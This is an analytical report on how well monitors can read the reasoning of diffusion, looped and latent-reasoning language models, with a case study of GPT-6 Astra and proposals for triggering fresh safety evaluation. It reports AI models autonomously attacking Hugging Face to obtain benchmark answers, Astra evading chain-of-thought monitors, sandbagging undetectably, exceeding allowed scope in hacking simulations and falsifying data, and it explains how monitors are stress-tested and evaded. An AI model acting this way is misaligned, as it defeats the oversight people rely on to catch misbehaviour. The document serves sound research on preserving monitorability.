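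The researchers did find rare cases in which second choices mattered. In one, they asked the model to write a letter and then the letter three places later in the alphabet. Its top choices were G and then J. When they made H more likely in the first slot but kept G on top, the second slot changed from J to K one step later. The model had computed an answer from a letter that wasn't its top choice. It could do this for several letters at once, but the researchers didn't find the effect when the task involved multiplication.

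In another case, the model had to write a sentence whose words read the same in both directions. Its draft began as a line about falling leaves, while "All for one and one for all" gained probability among the lower-ranked tokens and eventually replaced it. Deleting the idiom from those tokens could prevent the switch. Someone who read only the top token at each step would not have seen why the sentence changed. But the lower-ranked tokens were still ordinary words, so a monitor that received them could have followed the switch.

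### How the model reaches its answers

Algorithmic transparency is harder because any part of a DiffusionGemma draft can influence any other part. In the audit's case studies, DiffusionGemma does several things an autoregressive model can't.

Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. By the fourth step, the draft answer was 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. A step earlier, it had been split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and had kept two versions of the text that followed, shifted by one position, so that either answer would fit. The team found this somewhat concerning because it resembles a search through several continuations at once. So far, they have seen the model do this only to settle spacing, not to compare different ideas.

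When writing code, the model often drafts the main logic before the variables and comments that come earlier in the program. It also seems to predict the length of its answer almost immediately. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted with near certainty after one step that everything past position 55 would be blank, and the final answer was 50 tokens long.

The most important case for monitoring was a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones. The prompt required the model to write "Gold" instead of any 3 in the units place. In successful attempts, the model often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". The finished text doesn't contain the digit used in the calculation, so a monitor would need the drafts to see it. Including them would make the monitor's input much longer, and it would take more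 compute to process.

In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) measured the order in which the model accepts tokens. They recorded 600 answers across six kinds of task and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if tokens arrive strictly from left to right and 0 if order and position are unrelated. Mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended prompts scored between 0.43 and 0.60. Structured data in JSON format scored −0.04, so the order in which the model filled it in was almost unrelated to position.

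These figures describe a tendency rather than an exact sequence. In the longer kinds of answer, the model typically accepted 13 to 26 tokens at once, so nobody can say which came first. It also took back an accepted token 7.5 times per answer on average. An earlier, smaller run had suggested the model worked through neat blocks of 16 tokens, but Asaria and colleagues dropped that interpretation after collecting more data.

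When a monitor reads a model's working, it matters whether the model settled the working or the answer first. In the follow-up study, researchers replaced part of the working with random tokens throughout the generation process and checked whether the answer changed. On easy problems it often didn't, and the model tended to settle on the answer before finishing the working. On problems where the random tokens did change the answer, the model usually settled the working first. The working shown for an easy problem may therefore be a justification added after the answer, even though it appears first on the page. Autoregressive models also justify answers they have already reached, but a diffusion model's drafts can at least show when the answer settled.

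A high depth figure is a good reason to test a design, but it doesn't settle whether people can read the model's reasoning. DiffusionGemma looked opaque by that measure, yet its intermediate states turned out to be largely readable. Even so, reading those states isn't enough to understand the algorithm. An observer who sees a 3 in one draft and "Gold" in the next may still have to experiment to learn what the 3 was for.

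The result may not carry over to other diffusion models either. Google converted DiffusionGemma from a model that already wrote ordinary text, and DiffusionGemma's design pushes its vectors towards those for real tokens. Heavy reinforcement learning or a much larger canvas could make the intermediate states harder to read, so a developer that changes either should repeat the tests.

### The comparison with Gemma 4

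The audit also measured monitorability directly. Engels and colleagues gave DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 the same public set of tests, in which a monitor reads the chain of thought and the answer. Some tests add a hint or an opinion to the prompt. Others use problems that can be solved only in certain ways, such as with a particular theorem, and check whether the monitor can find that method in the text. The two models scored about the same, even though DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter and shorter chains are generally harder to monitor.

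That is reassuring, but the comparison covers only six of the twelve datasets. Five dropped out because at least one of the models didn't react enough to the change in the prompt. One of those five tests whether a model deliberately gives wrong answers to hide dangerous knowledge. The sixth excluded dataset tests whether a model lies about completing a task, and DiffusionGemma never lied. The comparison therefore shows that a monitor can follow how the model uses hints and theorems, but it provides little evidence about whether the monitor would notice deliberate deception.

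Most of the answers were also longer than one canvas, and reasoning between canvases works much as it does in an autoregressive model. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that monitorability could be worse within a single canvas. Short prompts that need real reasoning would test this.

Google DeepMind, which developed the model, also carried out the main audit. Its interpretability researchers worked with the team that built the model, which gave them detailed knowledge of the design but also a reason to want a good result. They were open about the audit's limitations, and the weights are public, so others could repeat parts of the work. The follow-up researchers repeated the token experiment. They also found that probes trained on Gemma 4 to detect 56 concepts mostly still worked on DiffusionGemma. Outside researchers should repeat the monitorability comparison too, because it bears most directly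 on safety. They could repeat such work on a closed model only if the developer gave them the drafts and vectors.

### Adding loops to the same model

For looped transformers, the cleanest experiment is to change the number of loops and keep the weights the same. Wang and colleagues did this with Ouro, a family of small open models from ByteDance that normally use four loops. They planted answers or conditions in questions from eight kinds of task. In their stress tests, they also told the model to conceal what it had used. These are the scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter model under a direct instruction to conceal:

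| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no comparable decline. Neither changes in accuracy nor the length of the reasoning explained the drops. In some examples with more loops, the model treated the planted answer as an independent check on its work, or left it out.

The looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the models also differ in training data and writing style. The Ouro result is also limited, because its developers trained the model for four loops and running it for eight goes beyond that training. Assessors should test monitorability at every loop setting the developer plans to use and include instructions to conceal, since a test at the default setting with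 cooperative prompts could have missed the whole effect.

Evaluators can also check which token a looped model would choose after each pass, because every pass ends at the point where the model would normally choose one. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, did this for eight models with up to 3.5 billion parameters. In six of them, 76 to 89 percent of answer tokens had reached their final value after the first pass. In Huginn, the model that Geiping and colleagues built, only 33 percent had done so, and it took 8 to 11 of the model's 16 passes to reach 90 percent.

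This suggests that most of these small models don't use their loops for long hidden deliberation about the next word. But the later passes keep changing the hidden state after the token has settled, and could be preparing information for words further on. Huginn also shows that looped models can use their loops very differently, so knowing that a model is looped is little help in judging how much it reasons internally.

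### Explicit and latent reasoning compared

Models that reason in vectors are the hardest case, because they may have no written reasoning to read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares them with models that write out their reasoning. All the models started from the same one-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open model from Meta. One wrote out its reasoning, one answered immediately, and two reasoned in vectors, one using a method called CODI and the other a method called SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT ties each vector to a written reasoning step during training and comes with a decoder that turns the vectors into text.

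The researchers added a hint, a sentence in which the user always suggested the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. A monitor then had to detect this reliance from the hinted run alone. Some of the models didn't use the hints much, so the researchers first trained all of them to do so.

They scored each monitor by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random case of reliance above a random case without it. Guesswork scores 0.5. The best monitor overall was a probe that read the model's activations as it wrote the answer. These are its average scores on data similar to its training data and on new datasets (the scores on similar data follow from the changes that the study reports):

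| Model | Maths, similar data | Maths, new data | Everyday questions, similar data | Everyday questions, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On mathematics, monitors that read the written reasoning did about as well as the probe, because a model that relied on the hint often contradicted itself. Its final answer disagreed with the last line of its working in 79 percent of cases when it relied on the hint and 4 percent when it did not. On everyday questions, the model could usually find a plausible argument for the hinted answer, so the figures were 26 and 7 percent. When the researchers swapped in working from unrelated questions to create more contradictions, the text monitor's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

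Turning the vectors back into text had mixed results. On mathematics, a simple method closed the gap with written reasoning by showing which tokens each vector most resembles. SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder didn't close the gap, and on everyday questions it turned every vector into the same empty phrase, beginning with "People". A developer that offers a decoder as a substitute for readable reasoning should have to show that the decoder helps a monitor.

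Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent. Their data support this for hints in a small model, but they don't show that people can read latent reasoning about as well as text. The probe also worked on the model that did no intermediate reasoning, scoring 0.88 on the new everyday questions. It was mostly detecting a trace the hint left in the answer itself. Monitors limited to the intermediate reasoning recovered only part of the signal.

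The probe also had the advantage of labelled examples of the behaviour it was meant to detect, which would often be unavailable in practice. The researchers could produce them by running every question with and without the hint. An ordinary language model needed no such examples to detect reliance on hints in the written mathematics, where it scored 0.87 on new data. It could also have detected a problem that nobody had thought to look for. If a model reasons in vectors, an assessor should ask which behaviours the developer trained its probes to detect, and what would detect the others.

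## A worked case: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Press reports before the release suggested that the company had changed the model's architecture, and OpenAI's own tests then showed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI has published a great deal about monitoring, but it is still unclear whether the architecture caused this difference, largely because the company has published almost nothing about it.

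### The report and OpenAI's reply

About two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), an analysis written the next day, the report compared the method to one by Geiping and colleagues and said OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible.

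Within hours Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained on X of "confused reporting" and wrote that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't say whether Astra loops. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI disputed the story, but doesn't say whether OpenAI disputed that Astra loops or only that looping made it less transparent. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

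Looped models can still write out their reasoning in natural language, and OpenAI has published excerpts of Astra's. Some coverage overstated what looping does. Kahn (2026), for example, wrote in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer.

Pachocki's figure is useful but imprecise. A model within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth could be half as deep or twice as deep. If the statement's "frontier models" include GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol without contradicting it. Pachocki also didn't specify whether the figure counts layers or smaller operations, or whether it is Astra's maximum depth or its usual one. The analysis's guess of three or four loops for Astra is based on the assumption that OpenAI started from a network somewhat shallower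 than GPT-4.

### What the system card says about the design

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long and unusually frank about the model's faults. In the section on data and training, OpenAI explains that it filtered the training data and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but doesn't mention layers, loops, parameters or training compute. The card gives no figure for the model's depth anywhere, not even Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4.

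Astra's system card discusses the model's architecture in only one sentence, in the section on monitorability. OpenAI writes that it is "quite confident" that the changes in how well Astra controls its chain of thought are "not differentially due to any architectural changes". The sentence doesn't specify whether the architecture changed at all.

OpenAI has revised the card several times:

| Date | Change |
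|---|---|
| September 9 | Explained which alignment tests it built after training, and added that finding no failures doesn't prove the model reliable elsewhere. Rewrote the section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored, and removed a comparison chart. |
| September 22 | Corrected Astra's health scores after finding a misconfigured test. Added updated alignment tests and results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. |
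| September 29 | Added results for dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. |

None of these revisions describes the architecture, and on October 20 the card still had only the one sentence. Kahn reported that Pachocki had promised to share more details. The EU's AI Office may know more from the reports that the Code of Practice requires.

The revisions also make it important to record which version of the card an assessor used. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page from launch day, has the original summary of the alignment results without the later sentence on their limitations. All these figures are for GPT-6 Astra and may not hold for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

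### What triggered the extra safeguards

Astra is very likely above the compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York. Raschka cites a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that OpenAI was training Astra on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, the training run would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about 12 days.

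The extra safeguards came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory, without offering it ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also gained unauthorised privileges on the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found a large improvement over Sol but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two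 sets of results are not entirely consistent, and OpenAI chose the more cautious classification.

OpenAI had already tightened its controls because of an incident in July, when several of its models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to a benchmark test. After that attack and the later finding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI encrypted Astra's weights, isolated its workloads more strictly and required an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use, inside the company and in most products.

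OpenAI doesn't attribute any of these measures to the architecture, and nothing in its framework required it to act on a design change. Some of the monitorability tests came from a suite the company already ran on earlier models. So OpenAI evaluated Astra thoroughly because of its hacking ability, not its architecture. It might have evaluated a looped model with ordinary hacking skills much less thoroughly.

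The new monitor reads Astra's chain of thought along with its actions, so one of the main safeguards against a more dangerous model relies partly on reasoning that has become less informative.

### Alignment and robustness

Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model stays within its limits:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal from an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
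| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unintended outcomes in simulated office work, without instructions on when to ask the user | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with those instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Resisted known attacks seeking high-risk biological help | 5.8% | 97.3% |

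The first two results are the most convincing, because OpenAI built those tests after it finished training Astra. OpenAI designed the off-limits target after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not train the model on similar traps, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks.

The jump from 6 to 97 percent in the last row exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI generated the attacks to beat earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. But the improvement is probably real, because half of the attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, and Astra also improved against attackers that adapt over several turns.

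The flags in simulated coding tasks have a more serious problem. OpenAI replayed real requests from its staff, and a monitor judged the responses by reading the model's chain of thought. A model that writes less about its misbehaviour could get fewer flags without behaving better. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raises this objection in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026). The objection doesn't apply to tests that measure what the model did, such as whether it attacked the planted target.

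Astra also voiced awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model voiced such awareness, Astra still had 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. But this correction can't remove cases where a model suspected a test and didn't write it down.

OpenAI gives the reasoning effort for many of these results but never the number of loops, and that number would matter if Astra can vary it. For each new model, the company does retrain the classifiers that read the model's internal states.

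### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything. It scored them with "g-mean²", which is based on this product:

share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 90 percent of real cases and clears 80 percent of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

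In ordinary conditions, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra writes less and sometimes writes nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed for longer ones. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in a medical test, where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers but Astra justified them in its reasoning as if it had reached them independently.

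Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but in one sabotage test this was because Astra hid its work more clumsily. OpenAI found no sign that it intended to hide less. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra, so reading actions as well didn't fully make up for the loss.

Astra is also much better at shaping its chain of thought on request, for example by avoiding certain words. OpenAI measures this ability, which it calls controllability, because a model could use it to hide misbehaviour. In chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5.

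When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it often got past monitors that read only its reasoning. Astra could also deliberately do badly on a test without revealing this in its chain of thought, and OpenAI concludes that if the model tried this, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Merely telling Astra about the monitor sometimes made it write less while it carried out a forbidden task. Monitors that also saw its actions caught nearly all the sabotage, although the production system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team immediately.

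OpenAI found that Astra couldn't secretly solve mathematics problems that required written reasoning while appearing to work on something else. The company infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks the model can do without a chain of thought. Mowshowitz replies that someone plotting a revolution can still use a notebook that the secret police read, by writing down only innocent facts such as train times. This is a good objection because a harmful plan may rely on reasoning that already looks harmless, and the experiment shows only that Astra couldn't disguise one kind of reasoning.

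### What outside testers found

OpenAI gave several organisations access before release and summarises their work in the card:

| Tester | Main results | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, alignment | Took part in out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 simulated hacking tasks, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly barred internet access. No sabotage of AI safety research | Astra often suspected a simulation |
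| UK AI Security Institute, monitorability | Followed instructions about its chain of thought in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol. Solved much harder problems without writing | Limited time, and no tests on long tasks with tools |
| Apollo Research | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, against 36 of 100 for Sol | Three days with a near-final version |
| Irregular | Solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol | Neither model solved any of the seven hardest |
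| SecureBio | Refused 82.9% of requests that it should refuse, against 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, against 99% | Covers biology only |
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions in outside content succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, against 27.0% for Sol | A fixed set of 1,810 attacks |

Four private red-teaming companies also looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt.

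The UK institute's alignment test is a useful check on OpenAI's own. Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's test, but it went out of bounds in 12 percent of the institute's simulations when the rules didn't mention internet access. In the trickier cases, it nearly always considered what it was allowed to do and often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after getting only an automated reply. The institute can't yet tell whether Astra would do this if it believed the targets were real.

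Apollo is even more cautious about its own low figures, which it considers weak evidence either way, for two reasons. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo also had only three days for testing, compared with the EU Code's 20 business days, and had access to the chain of thought on only two of them.

The UK institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. It also found that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries OpenAI provides through its public interface were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. An outside company that relied on these summaries for monitoring could therefore miss most of what the model wrote.

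OpenAI's accounts of these tests don't mention whether anyone outside knew the architecture or could change the number of loops.

### Did OpenAI cross a red line?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards nonprofit, wrote that if The Information's report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Kahn notes that Adler wrote this before Pachocki replied. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened at Hugging Face.

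The red line is informal. In their position paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing an architecture, but they didn't rule out looping. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write out long reasoning, much as earlier models do. The charge therefore looks too strong on the public evidence, although OpenAI could have answered it far better by publishing the depth of both Astra and Sol.

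Other critics worry more about future development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that Pachocki's statement was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. He asked whether a little extra training would let Astra use many more loops, and whether the design makes it natural to add far more in the next model.

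The strongest reason to treat looping differently from ordinary depth is that a developer may be able to train a model with few loops, which takes less compute, and raise the number later, as Geiping and colleagues did. Making a conventional model deeper requires more compute throughout training. But more loops don't always help. According to an AI-written summary of the research in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the largest looped model published so far, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two loops. If that pattern holds for frontier models, there may be little room to raise the number.

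Raschka considers looping a small change and thinks better training data and methods explain most of Astra's success. Better models also tend to write less, whatever their design. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80 percent more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, and Raschka doubts that many people consider Sol much less interpretable because it writes less. This is a fair explanation for shorter reasoning, but not for why Astra got so much better at controlling what it writes.

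### What could explain the decline

Pachocki wrote that monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published three days after the release, gives those reasons. It argues that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning itself. It also argues that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that better pretraining has made them much more capable even when they don't write out any reasoning. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author and now an OpenAI researcher, similarly attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to training directly on the chain of thought.

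Some of the published results support them. Astra's control over its chain of thought rose during reinforcement learning, when a model's architecture normally stays the same, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation. It could still have made this control easier to learn.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model released later in September, with the same types of data and methods as Astra. But GPT-6 Sol followed instructions about its chain of thought only 23.2 percent of the time, not far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.1 percent, so the newer training methods alone evidently don't produce Astra's 60.9 percent. Astra's greater capability could explain the difference. Its architecture could too, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-6 Sol has the same design.

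The best evidence that depth matters is Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK institute measured the length of mathematics problem that a model solves half the time with no chain of thought. The figure was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, though the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a similar result on a wider set of tasks, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. Astra improved clearly on tasks that need many sequential steps, such as following a chain of references, where extra depth should help.

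A rough calculation shows that a modest increase in depth could be enough. Earlier work cited in the analysis of Astra's architecture found that this time doubled with each 1.3-fold increase in layers. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes takes about 3.1 doublings:

1.3^3.1 ≈ 2.3

By that estimate, a model 2.3 times as deep as Sol could account for the whole jump, and Pachocki's statement allows for a model up to four times as deep. But the researchers aren't confident in the 1.3 figure, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The same analysis cites another rough estimate that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors in one sabotage test would take six to eight times as many layers. Extra depth might explain much of Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, but little of its skill at evading monitors.

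Mowshowitz argues that capability alone can't explain such a sharp decline. Astra is well above the earlier trend, and OpenAI research from March had found that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, whereas in Astra that control increased. Mowshowitz suspects that something else changed, perhaps the architecture or pretraining data that now contains many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models. The break from the earlier trend is a good reason to look for another cause, but it doesn't identify one.

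The drop could have come from both greater capability, as Korbak says, and the model's design, as critics say. If looping lets Astra do more before each token, it makes the model more capable and reduces how much it needs to write.

The public evidence shows that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and that training played some part, but it can't show how much the architecture contributed. To find out, OpenAI could run the same weights with different numbers of loops, as Wang and colleagues did with Ouro, or train a smaller pair of models that differ only in looping. It may have done so already, since it is "quite confident" in its conclusion, but the card includes no such experiment. The assessors OpenAI has since agreed to embed could check this if their scope includes the architecture.

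### The promise to withhold scaling

At the launch event, Pachocki said OpenAI would not accept a loss of monitorability beyond a certain level. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* quotes Pachocki as adding, "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence." In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki repeats that OpenAI will hold back on its own if needed, and argues that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

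This is a significant commitment for a leading developer, but outsiders can't yet hold OpenAI to it because, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out, the company hasn't explained how it would define the limit. The promise in the card is also weaker than Pachocki's. OpenAI won't accept further losses beyond the limit "without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", so it could continue if it developed another method it trusted, such as monitoring the model's internal activations. That exception is reasonable in principle, since readable text isn't the only possible safeguard, but it would be much easier to trust if OpenAI set the limit, and the standard for any replacement, before it trained the next model.

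## Choosing a trigger for fresh evaluation

No rule now in force reliably makes developers retest a model when its design changes. Several proposals could fill that gap, and they differ mainly in whether a change in design, a loss of monitorability or a gain in capability would trigger the tests. A good trigger would fire early enough for evaluators to prepare, but not so often that developers come to treat retesting as a formality.

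### Reporting depth before training

Opaque serial depth is a natural starting point because a developer can calculate it from the plans for a model. Under Redwood Research's transparency proposal, companies would report the depth of their near-frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. About every six months, outside experts would see the unredacted results of each company's monitorability tests, run their own tests and publish their findings. They might also do this whenever a new architecture or training method produced a near-frontier model with significantly greater depth.

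The proposal doesn't specify how large an increase in depth counts as significant, but ordinary growth offers a guide. Redwood Research estimates that depth grows 22 percent a year in standard models, so it would take about two years to reach a limit of 1.5 times its starting value. Running every layer twice would exceed that limit immediately. Each new model should be compared with the last one that outsiders reviewed, not with its immediate predecessor. Otherwise, a developer could raise depth by 40 percent four times in a row, making a model 3.8 times as deep, without triggering a review.

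Redwood Research wants the reports to cover internal prototypes too, partly because it is cheaper for a company to drop a design before scaling it up. Each company would also publish a policy explaining which architectures it thinks could reduce monitorability, what test results would make them acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. This policy may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because a company that has published its standard can't quietly lower it after seeing the results.

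Depth shows how much hidden reasoning a design allows, but not how much a model does. Redwood Research therefore suggests also comparing gains in capability without written reasoning with gains in overall capability. Suppose that in past releases, a 10-point rise in overall capability came with a 6-point rise on tasks done without written reasoning. A new design with the same overall rise but a 15-point rise on those tasks would deserve a review even if its depth looked ordinary.

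Companies will object that these reports expose trade secrets. A recent case suggests that outside review can work under heavy secrecy, though the public may learn little. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material. Evaluators could likewise report only whether a model passed the depth limit. Readers would have to trust the evaluators, but that is better than no review.

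### A minimum level of monitorability

A developer could instead promise not to release a model unless a monitor catches enough of its misbehaviour. This rule works for any architecture and doesn't require the developer to publish its design. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online post about reasoning in vectors, describes a similar rule that would stop a company from scaling further when monitoring fails. The company could resume scaling after reversing the change that caused the failure or finding another way to inspect the model, such as tools that interpret its internal states. The rule would therefore allow latent reasoning if somebody found a way to interpret it.

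Such a minimum needs an agreed score. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes a metric and a broad set of tests, which OpenAI developed to track how well people can monitor its models. But a score also depends on how hard testers try to make the model evade the monitor. Redwood Research sketches possible stress tests in which testers first tell a model to complete a forbidden side task without getting caught, then look for a more effective prompt, and then fine-tune the model to hide the task. Fine-tuning also helps if the model is deliberately doing badly on the test. A release rule would have to specify which of these levels the monitor must withstand, because a model could easily pass at the first and fail at the last.

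The main weakness of this trigger is that it comes late. By the time anyone can measure the finished model's monitorability, the company has paid for the training run and many of its staff want to release the result. They could argue that the testers pushed the model unfairly hard, or that a little fine-tuning has fixed the problem. Reversing a change of architecture would mean retraining the model. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to include.

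One reason to wait is that concrete evidence of harm is more persuasive than a depth figure, but that evidence could take several generations of models to appear. A new design might make little difference at first and then cause monitorability to fall faster with each release. By then, the company might depend on the design. A minimum level of monitorability is therefore useful as a final check, but it shouldn't be relied on for the first warning.

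A minimum score would also tempt developers to train the chain of thought to look readable. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises against training chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal, since the text is useful only if it matches what the model does. Any binding minimum should come with a ban on such training, or at least a requirement to disclose it.

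### Coordination between companies and countries

A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable could lose customers to one that doesn't. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, treats this as a coordination problem and calls what a company gives up to keep reasoning readable the "monitorability tax". Voluntary agreements between companies might be enough if the tax is low, but governments might need domestic rules or an international agreement if it is higher. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by one of the three, adds that governments could refuse to buy models below a certain level of monitorability.

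Nobody knows how large the tax is. The same post reports an informal survey of technical AI safety people, whose answers varied hugely. Their median estimate was that reasoning in vectors would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches human-level generality. The post's own guess is that if the advantage were more than about threefold, developers would probably adopt unreadable designs despite any agreement. Looping seems to offer much less. The 7 to 18 percent saving in training compute that Raschka cites is an advantage of at most about 1.2 times, so companies might give up little by agreeing to limit the number of loops.

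Voluntary disclosure has had mixed results so far. Davies and Bearman argue that shared reporting would assure each company that its competitors were taking on the same burden. Some companies already report bad news. Google DeepMind, for example, has described monitoring its Gemini 4 Argon model as "more challenging compared to past models". But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging a substantial decline, so Davies and Bearman doubt that pressure on companies' reputations is enough.

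A ban on unreadable reasoning could also backfire if the agreement collapsed after a few years, because companies might then put their accumulated compute into the banned designs and cause a sudden jump in capability. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* leaves open whether this risk outweighs the ban's benefit. A rule that requires tests without banning any design mostly avoids the problem, because companies could adopt new designs gradually while outsiders watched.

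Foreign competition is a stronger objection to a ban than to a testing rule. Testing is less of a burden than giving up an efficient design, and a government can require it for every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based. But the rule wouldn't cover models that foreign companies or governments use at home. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to govern models while they are running and found none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the models itself. Covering those models would take an international agreement, which the post describes as difficult but possible if the United States and China both come to see monitoring as essential. Even without an agreement, a domestic rule can protect people from the models they are most likely to use.

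### Perplexity as a yardstick

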